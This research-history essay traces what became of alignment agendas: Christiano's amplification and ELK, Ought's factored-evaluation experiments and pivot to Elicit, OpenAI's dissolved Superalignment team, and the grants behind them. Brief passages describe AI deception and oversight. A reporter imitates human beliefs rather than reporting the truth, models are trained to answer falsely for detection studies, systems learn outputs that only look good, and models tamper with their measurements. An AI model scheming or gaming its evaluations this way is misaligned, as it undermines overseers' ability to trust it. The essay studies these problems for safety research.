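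Amplification makes some of this information accessible, because a person helped by many copies of a model can check more than a person alone. But the person and the copies can only reach conclusions by splitting questions into parts. A network trained directly on a million patient records may pick up regularities that no chain of sub-questions would uncover. In that case, the amplified person predicts worse than the network, and so does any model trained on the amplified person's answers.

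Alignment researchers call the ideal version of amplification HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", a deliberately circular name. In HCH, a person can question copies of themselves, who can question further copies, and so on without end. Even with perfect distillation, amplification could not produce a model that knew more than this tree of people could work out.

The other limit is on the size of the tree, which nobody ever builds. After n rounds of amplification, the model stands in for a tree n levels deep. If every question splits into k parts, the bottom level holds kⁿ questions, so ten parts and nine rounds would give a billion. But each answer within the tree comes from a model that has to produce directly what the whole branch below it would have concluded. If that reasoning is too hard for the model, its answer is a guess, and the person one level up relies on it. Christiano still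 thought these trees could be arbitrarily large relative to the human overseer, but it now seemed to him that the models' capability limits their size. Researchers had found a similar limit in debate, where an argument can be too complicated for either side to locate the flaw.

Christiano had discussed some of these problems before 2018, but it wasn't clear then whether they would require a fundamental change to the algorithm or only some tweaks. His account doesn't suggest that a single discovery ended the work.

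The limits motivated imitative generalization, another training method, which is meant to let people use what a model can learn from data without having to trust the model. Developers search for a set of written notes, z, that people find believable and that would help them to predict known examples:

z* = argmax_z [log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)].

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the notes before seeing the data, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the question and correct answer in the i-th example. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability people would assign to that answer when using the notes. People then use the best notes, z*, to answer new questions, and developers train a model to imitate their answers. In the medical example, the notes might link a pattern in blood tests to a later relapse. Doctors could read this and reject it if it depended on something irrelevant, like the layout of one hospital's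 forms.

Useful notes would probably be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need amplification or debate to judge and apply them. This helps explain why Christiano called the method "pretty contiguous with IDA". He said it rests on very similar assumptions and that HCH limits its capabilities in basically the same way. He also said it clearly doesn't handle every case, at least without a lot of difficult extra work, and that he and his colleagues were turning to the hardest cases for methods of this kind.

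His methodology post from March 2021 describes the routine behind these moves. He proposes a training strategy that seems able to avert catastrophic misalignment in every case identified so far. Then he looks for a new case in which the strategy fails, and starts again. A "case" is a set of assumptions about the world and what a model would learn in training. It must be plausible enough to describe in a consistent story, but it doesn't have to be likely.

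He told the newcomer that he would be writing about the hardest cases "soon". He almost certainly meant *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he had founded, published in December 2021. If so, he replied between March and December of that year.

The ELK report uses the example of the vault with the stolen diamond. A model called the predictor works out what is happening in the vault and then predicts the video. Developers add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. They train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope it will still answer honestly in scenes people can't follow.

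To look for a failure, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each represent the world as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location. The reporter they want, the "direct translator", converts the predictor's variables into the human's. Another possible reporter, the "human simulator", works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. The two do equally well on the training scenes unless people mislabel some of them. The human simulator then scores better, because it copies the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that real models reason with Bayes nets. They consider this case because a model might, and they want a strategy that works in the worst case.

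They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. By 2023, Christiano and Xu were working on heuristic arguments, which explain a network's behaviour without proving it and which new information can overturn. These arguments relate fairly directly to ELK, because an explanation of why the predictor usually shows a diamond should stop working when a thief has swapped the diamond for a picture. That mismatch could serve as a warning even if nobody can question the model.

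The US Commerce Secretary announced Christiano's government post in April 2024, as reported in CDO Magazine's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Paul Christiano Named AISI’s Head of AI Safety* (2024). The job was to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities that matter to national security. In September 2026 Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He keeps his government position but will recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything related to OpenAI.

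In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three. He also wrote of the "continued difficulty of alignment", but mentioned neither amplification nor ELK. The omission is weak evidence of his view of either, since a statement about joining a board would not normally review research from 2018. The best evidence of what he thinks of amplification is still a forum comment about five years old.

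### Abandoned, replaced or continued?

Christiano's reply is fairly strong evidence that amplification had not been abandoned, at least as of 2021. His objections concerned how much it could do and whether anyone had fully worked it out. He said that the algorithm was "still not really fleshed out" and that each existing version was unsatisfactory in some way. One could fairly object that it is easy to call one's own old idea "plausible". He gave no sign of planning to return to amplification, but he didn't rule it out.

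Christiano drops a strategy once he can describe a case in which it fails, even if that case may never occur. Experimentalists usually drop a method because it did badly or seems likely to. He made this contrast himself when discussing recursive reward modelling, where the overseer judges an action after seeing its results. This lets a model act on intuitions that people don't share, but a group of weaker models then has to keep a stronger one in check. Christiano thought it quite plausible that the method would break down only long after AI had "fundamentally changed the game". He still wasn't comfortable relying on that in his own research, and called this "just a methodological choice by me". His move away from amplification is therefore weaker evidence against it than the same move would be from most researchers. A laboratory that only needs a method to work on its next few models might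 reasonably take up one he has dropped.

"Replaced" fits if we are classifying methods, and it is still the best single label for what Christiano's team did, though an imperfect one. Imitative generalization probably needs amplification to work, so it looks more like an extension than a substitute. ELK departs more clearly from amplification, although it is a problem to solve rather than a new training method.

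Researchers have an obvious motive for describing a change of direction as one continuing programme, as Christiano did, but the continuity seems real when his later work is compared with what he said before the change. In the 2019 interview, he already expected amplification's subproblems to outlast it. He also said that if the obvious approach failed, he would expect to learn from trying it which parts of the problem were difficult. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues then used the routine from the methodology post, as a game between a "builder" who proposes a strategy and a "breaker" who looks for a counterexample.

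This reading is also rather uninformative, because a programme of proposing strategies and breaking them could include almost any alignment method and would count as continuing for as long as anybody kept doing it. It suits someone whose unit of analysis is the problem, but even then it only covers Christiano's own research up to about 2023. There is no public record of him doing this work since he entered government, so whether the programme is still active depends on other people.

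### Who else carried on

No large laboratory seems to present amplification as its method, but parts of it are in use. Google DeepMind's MONA method, for example, rewards an agent for steps that an overseer approves in advance, so the agent doesn't learn to pursue long plans that only look good afterwards. Christiano had drawn the same distinction between judging actions with foresight and with hindsight, and amplification relies on foresight. This similarity doesn't establish that amplification influenced MONA, which would take statements from the people involved.

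ELK is easier to trace. Arb Research's 2025 review lists 9 outputs and an estimated 20 to 40 full-time workers under extracting latent knowledge, and 5 outputs under heuristic explanations. By this count, about ten times as many people were working on latent knowledge in 2025 as wrote the 2021 report. The estimate is rough, and 9 outputs is not many for that number of people. By comparison, the review lists 18 outputs for unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from models), with an estimated 10 to 50 workers.

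The newer work also has different aims. The review includes a paper on detecting anomalies in "quirky" language models, which are trained to give false answers in certain contexts, and an Anthropic study of lie detection on a set of dishonest models. Experiments like these test which techniques work on existing models. Christiano and colleagues wanted to start with the simple cases they could imagine, and expected experiments to come later. ELK is therefore active as a problem, but a newcomer who joins one of these teams after reading the 2021 report may be surprised by how little of the worst-case reasoning is left.

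### What happens to a field after its leader goes

Biomedicine has enough scientists to study this question statistically. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The paper uses an algorithm that matches articles by topic, without using citations or co-authorship, to define 3,076 narrow subfields around the scientists' last papers. It compares these with 31,142 similar subfields around scientists who were still alive.

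After a scientist died, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and after five years this rise offset the fall. The total increased by about 5%, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Most of the new papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Highly cited work grew the most, with papers in the top 1% by citations up by about 38%.

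If alignment behaves at all similarly, author tracking has a serious bias. Someone who follows the original authors and their colleagues will tend to conclude that the field is dying, because that is the group whose output falls. Following citations doesn't fully solve this. Azoulay and colleagues found that the number of papers citing nothing from the subfield grew by about 14%, while the number citing it didn't grow. That is a good reason to search for newcomers as well, and to search by topic.

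The percentages themselves shouldn't be carried over to alignment. Outsiders learn nothing from a scientist's death about whether the ideas were any good, whereas Christiano published his reasons for moving on, which may discourage others from taking up the work. He is also alive and prominent, so if outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading figure during that person's lifetime, as Azoulay and colleagues think, that reluctance may persist. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics, with its very small teams. ARC's theoretical work is probably closer to pure mathematics than to research at a medical school. Among the subfields of the most cited scientists, outsiders' papers grew by about 22% where the articles covered more varied topics and 7% where they were tightly clustered. That difference wasn't statistically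 significant, but if it is real, a small and close-knit agenda would attract fewer outsiders.

Open-source software is closer in scale, since one or two people often do most of the work. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They defined a project's core developers as the smallest group who were the main contributors to at least half its files. In 57% of projects this was one person. They counted a project as abandoned when all its core developers had left, and as surviving if at least one new core developer later took over.

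Of the 1,932 projects, 315 (16%) lost all their core developers, and 128 of those (41%) survived. A single new developer was responsible for the survival of 86% of these, and in 64% that person arrived within a year. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis in *Myth* on 36,464 projects, with much lower requirements for popularity. About 90% of these more ordinary projects had lost their core developers at least once, and only 27% of those recovered.

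The studies' figures may differ partly because their definitions of leaving differ. Avelino and colleagues count a developer as gone only if the project's latest change came at least a year after that developer's last one. A project where everybody stopped at once, which is the closest match to an alignment agenda that has gone silent, would not count as abandoned. The 41% therefore applies to projects where somebody was still making changes. Nourry and colleagues checked for a year without contributions, which should also catch complete stops, so 27% is probably the better starting point for a silent agenda. Surviving projects were younger than the others in the sample of popular projects but older in the large sample, so an agenda's age is little help in predicting whether it will find a successor.

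A year's absence also doesn't always mean that a developer has left. Avelino and colleagues tested this threshold on core developers who later came back, and found that 18% had taken at least one break of more than a year. With a two-year threshold, the figure was 5%. Papers take longer to produce than code changes, so both thresholds are presumably wrong more often for researchers.

The reasons people take over software apply less well to alignment agendas. Avelino and colleagues surveyed the new core developers, and 17 of the 32 who explained their motives said they had been using the project themselves. A company that depends on a piece of code has to fix it or replace it, but hardly anyone depended on amplification like that in 2021. On the other hand, 5 developers had trouble getting permission to change the original code, while an alignment researcher doesn't need permission to write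 the next paper.

The most useful result for tracking is that in 52% of the surviving projects, all the new core developers had already made smaller contributions before the old ones left. So after checking the people who wrote an agenda's core papers, it makes sense to check those named in the acknowledgements. Christiano and colleagues thank four people for discussion and comments on the ELK report: Shlegeris, Jon Uesato, Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky. By late 2025 Shlegeris was working on control and Karnofsky was at Anthropic, so neither is an obvious successor.

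## Following the organisation: Ought from factored cognition to Elicit

When an agenda's researchers all work for one organisation, following them individually may add little. Most of Ought's staff moved together from studying factored cognition to building Elicit, so a list of their later jobs doesn't show what became of the research. Comparing the organisation's work before and after the change is more useful.

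### How to make the comparison

Mission statements, job advertisements, products and research output are worth collecting from both periods. Mission statements are usually the least informative, because they are broad enough to cover almost anything the organisation might do next. Job advertisements show what it planned to spend money on, though plans fall through. Products show what its staff built, but product pages rarely explain how the products work internally. Research output is closest to the agenda itself, but it is subject to the same gaps and delays as any publication count.

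The next step is to describe each old activity without using its name, and then look for later work that fits the description. For Ought, one description is "people who haven't read a text judge an argument about it one step at a time". The activity was renamed if staff still do this under another label, and it stopped if nobody does, even if the old label is still in use.

It also helps to compare documents written for similar readers. Andreas Stuhlmüller co-founded both Ought and Elicit. Foresight Institute's *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, a profile for people interested in the long-term effects of technology, describes Ought as a non-profit that explored factored cognition as an approach to AI alignment. His entry in Elicit's *Our team* omits Ought and goes from his research post at Stanford to Elicit. Someone who compared an old profile like Foresight's with a new one like Elicit's would overestimate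 how much he had changed.

### What Ought was doing in 2019

Ought (2018) described its research as focused on factored cognition. Its staff built two apps, Mosaic and Relay, to test with human participants whether Christiano's idea of splitting up hard reasoning could work at all.

At first, participants split a task into pieces and did each piece. In March 2019 they switched to splitting up the work of checking someone else's answer, which Ought called factored evaluation. Instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant might decide which of two proposed answers was better. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the switch. Doing any interesting task in pieces took an extremely large tree of subtasks, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. If experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, it also makes sense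 to use them and put the effort into checking.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what the author of an album review thought of the album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review each gave an answer. One was honest and the other was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each reply started a smaller contest of the same kind, with a new judge. The trees of contests still grew too large. One had not reached a verdict after more than two months, 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people. Staff had hoped good strategies would emerge as participants played, but concluded that they would have to devise the strategies themselves.

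### The argument-evaluation experiment

Ought (2020) reported a simpler version that January. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that they were at least 90% confident was true, or at least 90% confident was false. The expert then argued for the claim in the form of a tree, with subclaims supporting the claim and quotations supporting each subclaim. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

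Judges who had not read the review saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. At the top of the tree, they assumed the subclaims were true and judged whether the main claim followed. Lower down, they judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim. At least four people judged each step. One bad step can ruin an argument, so the researchers accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

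The main analysis uses 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. The researchers also tested shallower trees, and for each depth they set the pass mark to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

| What the judges could see | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
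| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so the method caught some invalid arguments. In nine of the 25 full trees for false claims, roughly a quarter or more of the judges gave some step less than a 25% chance of holding, compared with only one of the 24 trees for true claims.

But the judges disagreed widely about individual steps, even though each argument had only one to five. They also tended to believe what they read, and on average they rated most steps above 50%, including steps in arguments for false claims. The results therefore depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judgments. Two other plausible settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. Since the researchers chose the settings in the table after seeing the data, 69% is probably too high.

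Many errors arose because short quotations left out context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. The evidence of their real age was scattered through the review, so the opposing expert, who could only use short quotations, could not point this out.

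The researchers proposed letting opponents explain an objection in their own words, simplifying each step, and building larger trees. They also wanted to have several people check each claim before anyone argued for it, give judges clearer instructions, and perhaps try an easier task, such as arguments about arithmetic. Ought's own employees had written both the claims and the arguments, so a better experiment would use independently chosen claims and an analysis fixed in advance. The researchers had not tried any of these changes and did not know whether they would work.

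The most important missing result for amplification and debate is the effect of depth. Both need people to judge very large trees, and Ought eventually hoped to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. In this experiment, an extra level of argument made almost no difference, and the researchers said they could not tell the two depths apart. Trees this small give only weak evidence either way.

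### From experiments to a product

In late 2020, Ought's staff wrote that they had wrapped up the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. By that account, the January report came out after the experiments had ended, yet it listed improvements for "next time". In October 2019, Ought was still trying to hire an engineer to lead the team building Mosaic2, a new app for such experiments. An outsider who read about the hiring or the planned improvements would have expected more experiments. Plans in a final report are therefore poor evidence that an agenda is dormant rather than abandoned.

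Elicit, Ought's next product, began as a tool for forecasters. It helped them turn their beliefs into probability distributions, track these over time and get alerts when a forecast changed. Staff hoped to automate more of the reasoning later. They then rebuilt Elicit as an assistant for reviewing scientific literature, and by August 2022 about 10,000 people were using it each month.

In the forum session, staff also gave the clearest explanation of why the experiments had ended. They said that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as choosing the method to test on it. When an experiment failed, they could not tell whether the method was wrong or the task was a bad test of it, and their findings seemed unlikely to carry over to real use. A product came with its own tasks, and they also said that they liked building things. This explanation fits the unstable results and doubts about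 the task in the January report, but by then the staff had a product to promote and had had more than two years to settle on an account.

In September 2023, Ought spun off Elicit as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to Ought (2023), an independent board that included Christiano approved the sale of Ought's intellectual property, and most of the staff moved to Elicit. Ought kept a stake in the company. The board expected Ought's operations to be minimal for the next few years, but said it might "resume activities" if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. Ought is therefore a dormant organisation with a stated condition for its return. That isn't enough to classify the experiments as dormant too, because the board didn't say which activities would resume, and most of the people who might run the experiments now worked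 for Elicit.

| | 2018–2019 | 2022 | 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Make AI as useful for open-ended questions as for tasks with clear feedback | Automate and scale open-ended reasoning | Scale up good reasoning |
| Jobs advertised | Experimenter, web developer, chief operating officer, engineering lead | Software, machine learning, product analysis, operations | Product managers, software engineers |
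| Products | Apps for running experiments | Elicit for literature reviews | Elicit for academia, drug companies and other industries |
| Research output | Experiments with human judges | Essays on supervising AI, and a software library for factored cognition with language models | Posts on checking model output, AI safety and planning |

Ought's mission hardly changed, so it is nearly useless for deciding which work stopped. The job lists are more informative. Ought wanted an "experimenter" at the end of 2018, but neither of the later lists includes one. The description of the old activity suggests that the experiments with human judges stopped. It is still unclear whether Ought continued to split up reasoning inside Elicit.

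### Continuation or pivot?

Ought's staff said in the 2022 session that Elicit's design was "an implementation of factored cognition". Their example was deciding whether a study was double-blind (neither the participants nor the researchers knew who got the real treatment). Elicit could split this into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were, then whether there was a placebo, and eventually whether a particular paragraph mentions one. A model can answer that last question fairly reliably, and a person can check the answer. This closely resembles the claim trees of 2020, with models doing much of the work.

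Ought also had a good reason to wait for better models before doing this. In 2019, its staff had trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split factual questions into searches, and the resulting system answered about 30% of the questions correctly. A co-founder later described Elicit as the natural continuation of the earlier experiments, now that language models could replace the participants.

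Outsiders were less convinced. One wrote that Ought had won early support for testing Christiano's ideas and had since "pivoted" to a product that didn't feel very related to alignment. Another counted roughly two pivots, first from factored cognition research to forecasting tools, then to a research assistant.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) offers a stricter test for deciding between these readings than whether Elicit splits up questions, which a lot of ordinary software does. Developers supervise outcomes when they tune a whole system for better final results, and process when they judge each part by whether it does its own job properly. A literature assistant could split every question into ten steps and still be supervised by outcomes, if its developers adjusted all ten together to please users. The steps might then stop doing what their labels suggest. Ought linked this to safety because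 a system trained only on results may learn to produce results that only look good.

On the continuation reading, Elicit's staff should still be supervising individual reasoning steps, whereas on the pivot reading this supervision should gradually give way to whatever customers reward. The evidence for 2022 mostly favours continuation. Staff described the system's separate parts and said they were not tuning them jointly. Users could mark wrong answers and contractors tested the system, but neither practice by itself shows that anyone was checking the intermediate steps.

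In October 2023, Elicit's staff wrote that they were building systems from task decompositions that people can understand, "with direct supervision of reasoning steps", and would build on the earlier factored cognition work. They presented this as one of the company's contributions to AI safety, alongside better reasoning about policy and other important decisions. When they announced the company's $9 million in funding, they wrote about finding papers, extracting information and serving over 200,000 researchers a month, but didn't mention factored cognition. Investors and safety researchers want to know different things, so the omission doesn't contradict the safety statement.

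The later evidence is thinner. In a January 2025 post, Elicit's staff argued that reinforcement learning cannot deliver safe long-term intelligence, which suggests that they still distrusted training on outcomes. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 interview with the founders, link to ICE, Ought's software library for combining language-model steps, and to Elicit's evaluation of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's large general-purpose models. If Elicit now relies on models like that, part of Ought's original safety argument is weaker. In 2022, staff wanted to use small models for the individual steps, partly because a small model is less likely to scheme unnoticed.

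Commercial work may have changed the priorities as well. According to Stuhlmüller's Foresight profile, the company now focuses on life sciences. Elicit's *Planning is unsolved*, a post from May 2026, is about why models help so little with planning a clinical trial or launching a drug. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an investor update, discusses tasks whose results are hard to verify, which is close to the problem Ought started with. In 2022, Ought's staff had said they would probably find it harder to balance research against the product as a for-profit. They had also predicted that developers everywhere would face strong pressure to tune whole systems for overall results.

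On balance, factored cognition as a method is best classified as absorbed into Elicit. The evidence for this is good up to 2023 and weaker since. A recent technical account of how staff train and check the separate steps would strengthen it, as would an outside test of whether those steps still do what they are labelled as doing.

Ought's experiments tested whether people who see only fragments can catch an expert who is trying to deceive them. Elicit's users mostly want accurate summaries of papers, and nobody is deliberately building a false argument for the system to catch. The product's success would therefore be little evidence of how the method would perform against a deceptive model. In the 2026 experiment on subtask delegation, splitting up the work helped with factual questions but not with detecting deception, which is a reason to assess the two separately. The critics who saw a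 pivot were largely right about the research question, even if Elicit uses the method exactly as its staff describe.

### Wei Dai's question and the case of Ergo

In about 2023, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often comments on alignment proposals, asked what had happened to the experiments. He was commenting on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Owain Evans, 2020), a forum post announcing the January report. He noted that the results did not seem very conclusive and that the promised follow-up had not appeared, and asked what this implied about "the viability of factored-cognition style alignment schemes". His was the only comment on the post, and nobody had replied to it by September 2025.

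Ought's staff had already given part of the answer publicly when they explained their reasons in the 2022 session. Wei Dai apparently hadn't found this explanation, which is easy to miss because it came in reply to a question about why Ought was building a product and not "working straight on alignment".

Ought's staff did not say in that reply what the experiments implied for the method. In a separate online exchange, another researcher suggested that they implied rather little, because Ought had picked tasks where success would support a case for safety, such as having people solve a textbook's hardest exercise without reading the book. On this view, failure by a small group at something that difficult would not show that factored cognition is unworkable. This reasoning seems right, but it also means that such experiments could keep failing for years without counting much against the method.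 Somebody deciding whether to give up on factored cognition needs a test that it should pass if it works at all.

Ought gave a much better answer to a question about Ergo, its software library for combining statistical models with human forecasts. In the 2022 session, someone building a similar library said that Ought seemed to have abandoned Ergo, and asked why. Staff replied that the bottleneck for many forecasts had turned out to be the underlying research and reasoning, not the software, so they had decided to work on those instead. They said they were still enthusiastic about projects like Ergo, and would gladly spend a few hours passing on what they had learned if a successor attracted at least five regular users.

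The reply gives a reason for stopping and a condition that anyone could check, which is more than most alignment agendas have. But meeting the condition would have led only to a conversation, and staff did not offer to restart the work. Whether Ergo was dormant or abandoned therefore depended largely on the person asking, who had a prototype and was considering merging the two projects. That person called the offer promising and said they might get back to Ought. The licence let anyone continue developing the code, so Ergo was arguably dormant in 2022, and an outsider was the person most likely to revive it.

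The two cases may differ partly because of where people asked. The question about Ergo came up in a session where staff had promised to answer questions, while Wei Dai commented on a post that was about three years old. His unanswered comment is therefore not evidence that Ought's former staff were unwilling to explain themselves. Writing to them directly would be a better test.

### When the team ends before the agenda

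OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system that could help align more capable ones. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, and the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left the company. This ended OpenAI's part in the research, though others judged that the research was continuing.

The 2024 Shallow Review nevertheless treated some of this work as continuing under other OpenAI teams. A reader questioned this in the comments, citing news reports that the team was gone and that Leike had accused OpenAI of falling short on its promised computing power even earlier. The reader had also seen no new work from OpenAI on building the automated researcher. One of the compilers replied that relevant work seemed to be continuing in OpenAI's alignment science group, but mainly argued that the agenda was alive elsewhere despite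 the loss of its flagship team. The reader agreed with this main point.

Neither of them cited a paper, so their agreement is only weak evidence. The list gives some support, because it has a section on getting AI to help solve alignment, with entries for groups at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and smaller organisations. But that aim is much broader than the Superalignment team's, and nearly any work on AI-assisted research would count as continuing it. OpenAI's specific plan, with its own team and a public commitment of computing power, had ended.

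The reader and the compiler could settle the matter quickly because the reader was asking about a team and the compiler was mostly defending an agenda. Elsewhere, the list separated the two less carefully. It still described recursive reward modelling as "one of the tools OpenAI will build", although the team that had planned to build it no longer existed.

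## Following the money

Ought's staff might have turned from experiments to a product because nobody would pay for more experiments. Funders' records often give the amount, date and purpose of each grant, so they are a fairly good way to check this. The same records help explain why any team has stopped publishing. A team with two years of salaries in the bank could still be working, while one with no money may have been forced to stop.

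### Reading grant records

The first step is to search funders' databases and recipients' announcements for grants to the agenda's researchers and their employers. Public lists of grants are incomplete. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reporting on the Long-Term Future Fund's payments to 34 grantees in the second half of 2021, say that two grantees asked not to have a public write-up. The fund also passed two grants worth $110,000 to private funders, and the recipients of three more, worth $102,000, withdrew after approval.

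Other grants are recorded twice. Open Philanthropy, the large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, supported Ought in January 2020. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists the grant as $1,593,333, but Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)*, from the foundation that seems to have paid most of it, lists $1,333,333. The $260,000 difference matches the amount that Ought credits to a partnership with two other donors, Effective Giving and Ben Delo. Adding the two entries would give a total of $2.9 million for a single grant.

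A grant for a named project is decent evidence about that project. A grant for the whole organisation is much weaker evidence, because the recipient can usually spend the money on something else the following year.

Start and end dates matter too, but databases often give only the award date. In 2018, Open Philanthropy expected its first grant to Ought, together with a separate one from Christiano, to last one to three years, depending on how fast Ought hired. That range is too wide to show whether a team ran out of money in a particular year.

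The hardest distinction to make is between a funder's refusal and an applicant's decision not to apply, because neither appears in the records. Even a known refusal may be weak evidence about the work. The Future Fund, a charity programme paid for by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded 4% of more than 1,700 applications to its open call, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). Its first reviewers thought a fifth of the applications deserved fairly close consideration, and the fund didn't support 82% of those. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 54% of applications in late 2021, excluding those it rejected at first glance, so a refusal there was probably a worse sign. A reader can find out what happened in a given case by asking the researchers whether they applied, to whom, and what reason they were given.

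### Ought's grants and its changes of direction

All three of Open Philanthropy's grants to Ought were for general support. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* dates the first to May 2018, and Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2019)* dates the second to November 2019. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* records that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, also gave Ought money in 2021. The Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) lists the last grant before the spin-off.

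| Date | Source of the money | Amount | Stated purpose | Ought's work at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 | General support, for research on deliberation and amplification | Early work on splitting up tasks |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 over two years | General support, for research on factored cognition | Last experiments on checking answers |
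| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1,593,333 | General support, for research on factored cognition | Experiments just finished |
| Second half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $542,000 | General support | Elicit |
| By June 2022 | Future Fund | $5,000,000 | Building Elicit | Elicit |
| July 2023 (published) | Future of Life Institute | $358,000 | General support | Elicit, shortly before the spin-off |
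| September 2023 | Investors in Elicit | $9,000,000 | Seed funding for the new company | Minimal |

Funding played no visible role in Ought's first change of direction, the switch to factored evaluation in March 2019. The switch came between two grants, and Open Philanthropy renewed its support eight months later.

The experiments didn't end for lack of money either. Ought's staff ended them in late 2019, and Open Philanthropy awarded Ought almost $2.6 million between November 2019 and January 2020. Ought announced a total of $3.8 million, including $900,000 from Christiano and smaller gifts from others. The announcement is undated, but Ought's *Updates* lists it between the January 2020 report on the experiments and the October 2020 post about forecasting. So the experiments stopped at about the time Ought could afford many more of them. This fits the staff's explanation that they couldn't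 find tasks that tested the method well.

Donors had reason to expect some change. According to Open Philanthropy's 2018 write-up, Ought planned to become more "application-driven" over time, depending on its results. Open Philanthropy saw the plan's flexibility and Stuhlmüller's readiness to adjust it as points in favour of the grant. It didn't expect many academic papers and would have treated any as a bonus. Anyone judging Ought by its publication count would therefore have been using a standard that its main funder had explicitly set aside.

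The descriptions in the grant records lagged behind the work. The January 2020 entry still describes Ought as conducting research on factored cognition, though the experiments had just ended. The two-year grant from November 2019 would have run until late 2021, so anyone who relied on its stated purpose could have listed the experiments as active for nearly two years after they ended.

The $5 million from the Future Fund is the only grant in the table given specifically for Elicit. It came more than a year and a half after Ought announced the product, and so after the change in direction. The fund's staff described the work as relevant to alignment, through "scaling human supervision via process-based systems", and didn't mention the older experiments.

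Ought spun off Elicit in 2023 largely for financial reasons. Ought's board said that the sale would let Elicit raise funding and grow, and that the stake Ought received made the sale financially prudent for Ought too. But Elicit had already been Ought's main work for about three years, so the investment doesn't explain why the experiments had ended. Elicit raised its $9 million in a round led by Fifty Years, a fund for technology start-ups, with individual investors including a former head of the drug company Novartis. Some of the investors knew about alignment, but people buy shares in a company for many reasons, so the size of the round is very little evidence about factored cognition.

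Open Philanthropy's absence after January 2020 is harder to interpret. By July 2022 it had still given Ought only the three early grants, about $3.1 million in total. In 2018, it had said that the official in charge would lean strongly towards renewal if it and its advisers found Ought's research progress impressive. The lack of a fourth grant could reflect a poor verdict on Elicit or on the experiments, or Ought, which had found other donors, may never have asked for one, and the public records don't show which.

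The early grants also weren't independent endorsements. Christiano was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, and the 2018 write-up gives his enthusiasm as a reason for the grant, adding "we trust his judgement". He also donated his own money and later sat on the board that approved the sale. When one person's opinion affects an agenda's papers, grants and main organisation, agreement among the three is much weaker confirmation than it looks.

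Whether Ought returns also depends on money, because the board tied that to Elicit's profits. Outsiders may find this hard to check, since a private company doesn't have to publish its accounts.

### Why budgets seldom map onto agendas

Ought was small and worked on roughly one project at a time. Most funding goes to organisations with several projects, and somebody has to decide how to divide the money among those projects.

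The 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* lists resources of $5,300,000 for Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, under two separate agendas. One tests whether a developer's safety procedures would catch a deliberately misaligned model, and the other tries to detect when a model tampers with the measurements people use to judge it. Both entries are marked "whole org", meaning that the figure covers the entire organisation, so adding them together would give $10.6 million, twice what Redwood had.

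The second entry estimates about 2.5 full-time workers, so taken literally it implies $2.1 million per person. Splitting Redwood's budget in proportion to the estimated headcounts, 10 and 2.5, would give the first project $4.24 million and the second $1.06 million. This split is more sensible but still rough, because Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt appear in both entries and their time may be counted twice.

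The same list puts the Center for AI Safety's whole $10,618,729 budget under work on catching deceptive models by indirect signs. That figure includes the Center's other projects and leaves out money for researchers elsewhere whom the entry names, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

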